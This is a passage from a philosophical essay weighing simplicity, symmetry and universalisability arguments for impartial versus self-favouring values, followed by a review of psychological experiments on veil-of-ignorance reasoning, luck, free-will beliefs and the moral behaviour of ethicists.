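In the theory Leuenberger uses, though, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so 33 bits divide it by 8.6 billion. There are also about 8 billion people who could be favoured, so the functions that each favour one person together have about 93% as much probability as the impartial function. Simplicity therefore counts heavily against favouring Ann in particular, but hardly at all against favouring some person or other.

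Ann can also avoid most of the 33 bits. An outsider needs them to pick her out, but she can just say "me". The instruction "favour whoever is following this instruction" contains no name and would be the same in all 8 billion people. In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which one could save either a chambermaid or Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands. Godwin would have saved the archbishop even if the maid were his own mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes him asking "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'" to overturn the decisions of truth. The pronoun does shorten descriptions, whether or not it has any moral force. Leuenberger's own calculations take the agent's present state of mind as given, which makes the agent very easy to pick out.

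His main argument doesn't lead to equal weight either. Under it, an agent should give another mind a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the length of the shortest program that would produce a description of that mind from a description of the agent's. If a stranger's mind takes ten more bits to reach than the agent's own mind tomorrow, the stranger gets about a thousandth as much weight. Leuenberger says that utilitarianism is more rational if other people's weights are, on average, close to the weights of one's own future states, and that egoism is more rational if they are tiny by comparison. He leaves the calculation to future research. He also suggests that engineers could build synthetic minds on hardware that made them extremely hard to locate in a description of the physical world. These minds would then have almost no weight, and people could exploit them freely.

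Someone who wants the simplest possible values has a more basic problem. The shortest utility function of all gives every outcome the same score, so an agent that adopted it would want nothing. We could insist that the function value *something*, but then we have to count what it takes to define "everyone". Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to recognise welfare in a human brain and 5,000 to recognise it in anything that might have it, including chickens and paperclip makers. With these invented figures, the lengths are:

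| What the function values | Bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost 0 |
| One person's welfare | 1,000 + 33 = 1,033 |
| Everyone's welfare equally | 5,000 |
| Everyone's welfare, with extra weight for one person | 5,000 + 33, plus a few for the size of the extra weight |

Equal weight is simpler than the agent's present weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because those require both the long definition and the favourite. But egoism is simpler still. An agent that set out to tidy up its 0.9 could therefore end up at 1 instead of 0.5. (Hanson's search for a principled way to sort his influences also led him away from equality.)

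The figures would change with the programming language. In one language "everyone" might be a basic term and "me" a long definition, and in another it might be the reverse. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, which limits how much the choice of language can matter, but that length could easily exceed 33 bits. Leuenberger acknowledges the problem and suggests that people agree on one standard mechanism for computing, but an egoist has no obvious reason to accept a standard that makes egoism look complicated.

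### Simplicity and truth

Even with an agreed standard of simplicity, an agent would need a reason to want simple values. In science, the usual reason to prefer simpler theories is that they are more likely to be true. If ten measurements lie close to a straight line, a scientist will trust the line over a complicated curve that passes through all ten exactly, because the eleventh measurement will probably fall near the line. But no future measurement could show that a preference for one's own welfare is mistaken. Leuenberger says that experiments can't decide questions like this one, and concludes that the best anyone can ever do is a mixture of all possible views, weighted by their simplicity. One could just as well conclude that there is no true answer here for simplicity to help us find.

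Moral realists can reply that moral truths exist and that simple principles are more likely to capture them. Sidgwick thought that philosophers should seek "unity of principle", even if this meant correcting common sense. W. D. Ross disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science, and thought that a theory shouldn't discard them to make itself simpler. In his view, utilitarians did this when they treated their neighbours only as people they might benefit. A neighbour may also be my creditor, my child or my friend, and Ross thought these relations matter in themselves. If he is right, the simpler theory leaves out some of what matters morally.

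Ross allowed that the history of a conviction could count against it. He suggested that research might show some of our strongest moral repulsions to be relics of forgotten totems and fetishes. But he would give up a conviction only if it conflicted with others that survived reflection better, not just for the sake of neatness.

### Rules that name nobody

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought symmetry was part of what moral words mean, so that anyone who uses them is committed to it, whatever their taste. He held that moral judgements are universalisable, meaning that someone who judges that one person ought to do something must make the same judgement about anyone in a situation with the same general features. These features can be as detailed as one likes, but they can't include a particular person's identity.

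The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes Hare's best-known example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B says only "I will put A in prison", there may be no argument against him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle by which C should put him in prison too, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare thought the argument works even if B owes nobody anything, since B must still accept that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's position.

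Likewise, if the agent with the coin says that it ought to keep its ten units, it must accept that the stranger ought to do the same when this deprives the agent of fifty. The agent may accept this happily. The rule "Everyone should favour their own" names nobody, and if Ann and Ben trade places, it applies to each of them in the same way as before. Brad Hooker, discussed in the entry on impartiality, points out that people can impartially apply a rule that requires partiality, such as a rule that parents should take care of their own children. O'Neill (1998), in *Form and scope*, describes philosophers who accept principles that are universal in form but cover only the members of a particular community. So Hare's requirement rules out "Ann counts nine times as much as anyone else", but it seems to allow favouritism that is open to everybody.

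Hare tried to close this gap in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that prescribing a rule for everyone means prescribing it for every position one might occupy. The word "I" doesn't tie a person to any particular role, and imagining oneself in a role means giving its occupant's preferences weight as if they were one's own. The agent must therefore consider being the stranger. Under a rule of keeping the ten units, the agent gains 10 in its own position and loses 50 in the stranger's, so it can't sincerely prescribe the rule. This argument led Hare to a form of preference utilitarianism.

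Few philosophers believed that the logic of "ought" and "I" could prove so much. Hare held that he might have been Napoleon. But someone can understand exactly how badly Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo and still hope that he loses, even in an imagined case where they are Napoleon. Hare also accepted that anyone can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgements, so the agent can keep its ten units without ever saying that it ought to.

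Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, argues that symmetrical partiality requires treating "right" as agent-relative, like "prudent", so that what is right for one person needn't give anyone else a reason to want it. Suppose a mother thinks it right for all parents to look after their own children. Pettit thinks that calling something right gives her a reason to want it to happen, so she has a reason to want every parent to do this. She might achieve more of it by touring the country to preach family duty while neglecting her own children. If she believes she should stay at home, she has to use "right" in the agent-relative sense. Pettit calls this a substantial drawback but doesn't say it defeats the view, and many defenders of partiality would probably accept it. Even if they refused, it wouldn't follow that everyone deserves equal weight, since the touring mother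 is still encouraging parents to favour their own children.

Symmetry also leaves open which impartial rule to choose. If a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five, "save the greater number" treats them all alike. So does the philosopher John Taurek's proposal to toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance. And some symmetrical procedures are plainly wrong. The entry on impartiality gives the example of a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons will get an heirloom, after promising it several times to one of them. The toss is even-handed, but the promise makes the sons' cases different. We have to know which differences matter before we can treat like cases alike, and the egoist and the egalitarian disagree about whether it matters that a life is one's own.

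### Where the taste for symmetry comes from

The aesthetic argument uses one preference, a taste for symmetry, to overrule another, but that taste also has a cause. Scarry mentions research from the 1990s, which she calls controversial, claiming that birds and butterflies choose symmetrical mates, possibly because symmetry is a sign of sturdy genes, and that infants stare longer at symmetrical faces. If this research is right, an agent may dislike its unequal weights partly because its ancestors disliked asymmetrical mates, an origin that supports the preference no better than a coin toss would.

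McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, argues that a scientific community comes to find a property beautiful to the extent that theories with that property have succeeded. He thinks something similar happens in architecture, where the first designs to make full use of a new material often look ugly, but people come to admire them as the material proves useful. Beautiful theories may still be false, but if some kind of beauty does go with success, scientists who keep adjusting their tastes in this way should eventually learn which kind.

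A physicist who learns how her love of symmetry arose still has some reason to trust it in physics, where symmetrical theories have often succeeded. To trust it in ethics, she would need a similar record for symmetrical moral theories, and people disagree about what success in ethics would be. If success means fitting our considered convictions, then moral theories have to be tested against the conviction that we owe more to our own children than to other people's.

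As with the agent's aversion to luck, a defender of impartial values can't dismiss partiality for having a cause and then exempt the taste for symmetry. They also can't favor the taste for symmetry on the grounds that more creatures share it, because love of one's own children is at least as widespread. Smith's point about pleasure applies here too, since even a desire that everyone alive shares may be one they could all have lacked.

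A more promising argument is that the taste is more *central*. An agent relies on it when it does mathematics, compares theories and checks its own arguments for special pleading. The agent would have to change a great deal to lose that taste, but it might drop its 0.9 and keep almost everything else. Someone looking for reflective equilibrium could sensibly revise the preference that less depends on.

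This could well be true of the agent with the coin, but is less likely to be true of people. The philosopher James Griffin thought that nobody can fully flourish without becoming partial to particular people and causes, and that this partiality becomes part of the person. A father who stopped favouring his children would have to rethink his home, his work and most of his plans. He may also love symmetry in a proof without wanting it in his affections.

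An agent that wants its weights to be symmetrical still has to decide how much it wants this. With its present weights of 0.9 for itself and 0.1 for the stranger, keeping ten units scores 9 and giving the stranger fifty scores 5, so it will give only if it values acting without favouritism at more than 4 on the same scale. If the choice is between a hundred units for itself and five hundred for the stranger, the scores are 90 and 50, and it would have to value acting without favouritism at more than 40.

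## What happens when people reflect on luck, origins and fairness?

Psychologists can measure how strongly people want to avoid favouritism. They could test Newsome's prediction directly by convincing people that genes, upbringing or chance had produced some of the preferences that matter to them, then checking whether those people gave others' preferences more weight. The best-known experiments test only parts of this. Some ask people to choose without knowing who they will be, some give people information about luck or causation, and some examine how studying ethics affects people.

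Work on language models has the same gap. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how models trade off the lives of people from different countries, but not whether those trade-offs change when a model reasons about its training.

### Students behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out on his own what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (*Choosing Justice*, 1992) doubted that one person could predict how a group would settle this question, so they ran 98 experiments with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

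Most of the groups had to agree on a rule for distributing income. Suppose these were the possible distributions (the figures are invented):

| | Lowest income | Average income | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $14,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| B | $11,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $5,000 | $27,000 | $60,000 |

A group could make the lowest income as high as possible, which selects A, or maximise the average, which selects C. It could also maximise the average subject to a limit, such as a minimum income of $10,000, which selects B, or a maximum gap of $15,000, which selects A. In most versions the students then drew their incomes by lot and received a small cash payment based on that income. In others they earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, but the group discussed the rules before learning what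 the task would be.

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about three-quarters chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten maximised the average with no minimum, which is close to Harsanyi's answer. Only one group chose the rule Rawls had expected, which makes the lowest income as high as possible, even though some versions of the experiment tried to make the worst outcome more frightening by widening the gaps between incomes or framing the payments as losses. In a later study that offered 470 people a similar set of rules, only 11% ranked Rawls's rule first.

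The groups also agreed surprisingly easily. Every group that could talk for as long as it liked reached a unanimous decision. Seven Polish groups failed to, but the experimenters there had inadvertently cut off discussion after five minutes. The North American groups set the minimum income at an average of a little above $10,000 a year, roughly the poverty line, while the Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

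So people who don't know their future income want to protect whoever ends up at the bottom, but most accept any amount of inequality above that. One student wanted to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry". It is hard to tell how much of this was concern for others, since a selfish person would also want insurance against ending up poor. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) separates the two motives by giving people a second choice, between investments with the same odds and payoffs for them but no effect on anyone else. Someone who only wanted insurance would make the same choice both times. Instead, participants fell into clusters with different attitudes towards equality and total wealth, and those attitudes had little to do with how they felt about risk.

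The veil of ignorance in these experiments hid much less than Rawls's does. The students didn't know what they would earn, but they knew their own talents, tastes and political opinions. Nothing prompted them to ask where those had come from.

### After the veil comes off

The agent with the coin already knows who it is, so it matters more whether choosing behind a veil of ignorance changes what people do afterwards. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on this with more than 6,000 participants.

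One experiment used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Their chance of living would be five in six if the person was pushed and one in six otherwise. When they then judged the ordinary version, they approved of pushing more often than people who hadn't done the exercise.

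The result was similar when real money was at stake. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a study in which American participants chose between giving $200 to an Indian charity that could cure two people of blindness and giving it to an American charity that could cure one. The researchers carried out one randomly picked participant's choice. People who had done the exercise chose the Indian charity much more often.

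In 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, psychologists tried the same exercise on a choice between two patients. One was 65 and had arrived first, and the other was 25 and had arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. In a study of 414 people, 53% of those who did not do the exercise thought it acceptable to give the last ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 66% of those who did. In an exact replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 53% and 61%. The exercise had its largest effect on people aged sixty or over, whose approval rose from 33% to 62%, though only 110 of them took part.

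This is good evidence that a short exercise can make people less partial to their own group. But the exercise tells people to imagine an equal chance of being each person, and, as with Harsanyi's observer, that assumption leads to giving everyone equal weight. Huang and colleagues confirmed this with 735 people who considered a self-driving car that would kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people. Others imagined a 90% chance of being the passenger, which takes about as much arithmetic and imagination. Those who had imagined equal chances were later more willing to sacrifice the passenger. Impartial thinking therefore caused the difference, but the experimenters had told people to think that way.

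What people choose behind the veil also depends on the options. In all these dilemmas, the choice that saves the most people or the most years is also the best gamble for someone who could be anyone. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes asking people to choose principles for an AI from behind a veil. Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* that the veil led people in that study to prioritise the worst off. The University of Graz's *Making Morality Impartial* project, which runs until September 2028, is investigating how far irrelevant factors influence the judgements people reach this way.

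### Less selfish but further apart

The most instructive experiment for Newsome's prediction may be Kurschilgen's (2023) in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, which didn't tell people what to imagine. Kurschilgen recruited 640 people in Bonn, mostly students. Half of them made 36 choices that affected both their own earnings and a partner's. Some had said which option was morally right in each choice before they knew whether they would be the one choosing.

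People who had done this gave up almost twice as much money as those who had not. On average, their choices were 71 tokens away from the most selfish ones, compared with 37 for the others. (A hundred tokens were worth one euro.) The effect also appeared in a second pair of groups, who could see how earlier participants had chosen. There the figures were 60 and 32.

But some people thought it right to give up ten tokens to make a richer partner even richer, and others to make a richer partner poorer. In one choice, a person could keep 110 tokens and leave the partner with 120, or take 100 and give the partner 204. In another, they could keep 90 and leave the partner with 180, or take 80 and cut the partner to 96. Reflection increased the spread between the two groups by about a third, moving men towards larger totals and women towards equality.

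Of the people who had stated a moral opinion, 47% wanted larger totals. They came closest to giving both people equal weight, since they counted a token for their partner the same as a token for themselves. Another 18% wanted equal payments, which is distributive egalitarianism, 18% wanted to help whoever was poorer, and 14% thought it morally right to choose selfishly. Asking people what is right therefore seems to make them less partial but leave them disagreeing more about what fairness requires. The size of the effect is uncertain, because people could see their earlier answers on the screen as they chose, and some may only have wanted to look consistent.

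People also reach different conclusions when they try to make their judgements consistent. Most approve of diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to save five. When Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, had people consider both cases together, many stopped treating them differently, but some did so by approving of both actions and others by rejecting both. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Reflective equilibrium involves seeking both consistency and reasons, but in these studies neither reliably moved people towards adding up everyone's welfare.

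### Learning about luck

*Why Luck Matters More Than You Might Think* (2016), by the economist Robert Frank, describes an experiment close to Newsome's idea. Frank's research assistant, Yuezhou Huo, asked people to think of something good that had recently happened to them. Some listed causes beyond their control, such as luck or a helpful teacher, and others listed their own qualities and actions. When they later had the chance to give some of their payment to charity, those who had listed outside causes gave 25% more. Frank describes the result only briefly, and it concerns good fortune rather than preferences, but it suggests that thinking about luck in their own lives can make people more generous.

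A much larger experiment suggests that people resist drawing a similar conclusion about other people's choices. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) asked Americans to divide money between two workers who had chosen how many tasks to complete. A lottery had given one worker 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. In one condition, the workers chose how hard to work before learning their rates. In the other, they already knew their rates, and those on the high rate completed about three times as many tasks as those on the low rate. Someone who wanted to remove the effects of luck should have compensated the low-paid worker in the second condition, because the lottery had discouraged that worker from trying.

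People rewarded effort equally in both conditions. With about 9,000 respondents across the experiments, Andre could rule out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points in the disadvantaged worker's share. Respondents hadn't overlooked the lottery's effect, since they slightly overestimated it when asked. Reminding them of it just before they divided the money made no difference.

Telling people exactly how much this particular worker would have done at the higher rate did lead them, on average, to compensate the worker for the bad luck. Even with this information, Andre estimates that only 28% of people wanted to reward workers for what they would have done in equal circumstances, while 40% still wanted to reward what workers had actually done. Another 16% accepted any inequality, and 15% always wanted equal pay.

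The results were similar for more realistic cases. Participants considered a person who grew up in poverty with few opportunities, made hardly any effort and ended up much worse off than somebody else. Although 73% thought the circumstances were unfair, 82% thought the outcome was fair.

This is evidence against a simple version of the prediction, that people stop holding a choice against someone once they see it has an outside cause. Most participants saw the cause and accepted the result anyway. The experiment also supports a point about contingency, because people cared more about what a worker *would* have done once they knew it for certain, and nobody can know for certain what they would have wanted with another upbringing. However, the participants were judging strangers and had no money of their own at stake. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian found in *When merit breeds luck (or not)*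 that when people have money at stake, self-interest is the main influence on how much they redistribute, and not knowing their own position makes them less selfish.

People in rich countries often don't realise how lucky they are by world standards. Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *Your Place in the World*, interviewed a representative sample of Germans face to face over two years. Respondents systematically underestimated their position in the world's income distribution. Learning that they were richer than they had thought didn't affect their support for policies to reduce global inequality.

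In an experiment reported in *Misperceptions of Relative Affluence and Support for International Redistribution* (Nair, 2018), Americans who learned about the global income distribution became more supportive of foreign aid, and gave 55% more to charities abroad than those who hadn't. Nair found no change in views on foreign aid among people who had already estimated their position in that distribution correctly, which suggests that the surprise mattered. He cautioned that nobody knew how long the new attitudes would last.

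The two studies took place in different countries and measured somewhat different things, so they may not conflict. In both, participants learned their rank and were left to think about luck on their own. A German engineer who learns she is among the richest people in the world might think about the accident of being born in Germany, or about how hard she studied. Even if she thinks about luck, she is thinking about her income, and she could decide to share more of it without changing her mind about whose preferences matter.

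### Doubting free will

If preferences have causes, so do choices, and some people conclude that nobody has free will. Psychologists have studied how this belief affects behaviour. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion. These students then cheated more on an arithmetic test than students who had read another passage. In *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009) found that statements against free will also made people less willing to help others.

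Other evidence suggested that causal explanations can make people kinder. Shariff and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, found that people who had read Crick's passage recommended a prison sentence of about five years for an imaginary killer, while other people recommended about ten. Together, the early results suggested that people became more forgiving of others but also more selfish.

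Most of these findings have held up badly. Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the cheating experiment in several laboratories and found no clear effect. Genschow and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading texts against free will weakened people's belief in it slightly, by about 0.29 standard deviations. But after accounting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that this changed how people behaved or how much they wanted to punish.

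This is at most weak evidence against Newsome. Reading a page of Crick barely changes what most people believe, so it probably wouldn't change much else. The passage is also about human behaviour in general, and a reader can agree that neurons cause all behaviour without ever wondering why she in particular prefers her own children to other people's.

### People who think about ethics for a living

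A few minutes in a laboratory may be too short a time for reflection, but professional ethicists have spent years reflecting on moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed nearly 600 American professors, including ethicists, other philosophers and people in other fields. They asked about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against other evidence.

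Ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions but didn't behave noticeably better. For example, 60% of them thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the non-philosophers said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The ethicists again behaved no better on most questions. The exception was eating meat, which the ethicists disapproved of more and reported doing less.

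These comparisons can't show how studying ethics changes a person, because people choose whether to become ethicists. Perhaps those most tempted to behave badly are drawn to the subject, and would have behaved worse without it. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a controlled experiment designed to avoid this problem, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read and discussed one on charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

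Before the classes, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Of the students who had studied meat, 43% said that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In a follow-up with three more classes, the same researchers again found that students bought less meat after studying the topic.

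This is the clearest case in which moral reflection led people to give more weight to creatures outside their own group, and it changed how they spent their own money. But it isn't clear which part of the teaching caused this. The students heard an argument about how animals suffer, and some watched a film about it. They didn't study where their taste for meat came from, and a class on that might have had no effect or might have made them more attached to meat. Someone else also chose the argument they heard, so the experiment is weak evidence of where they would have ended up by reflecting on their own.

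### Explaining where a belief came from

Debunking people's partiality would require telling them how they acquired it and thereby making them less confident in it. *When and Why People Think Beliefs Are "Debunked" by Scientific Explanations of Their Origins* (Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, 2020) reports five experiments on how people react to scientific explanations of the origins of religious, moral and scientific beliefs.

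People didn't generally think that explaining a belief discredited it. They tended to think an explanation supported the belief when it described a part of the brain working properly, but not when it described a malfunction. This was also true of genetic explanations. Their judgements depended on whether the mechanism was working properly, not on how common it was. People were also more sceptical of an explanation that traced one of their own beliefs to a malfunction than of one that did the same for a belief they rejected.

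Evolutionary accounts of parental love describe a mechanism that is working properly, so a father who hears one may well become more confident that he is right to put his own children first. Philosophers such as Singer would say that most people reason badly about such cases, because a mechanism can work exactly as evolution shaped it and still have nothing to do with moral truth. But Newsome's prediction is about what people do when they learn about their origins, and that includes people who reason this way.
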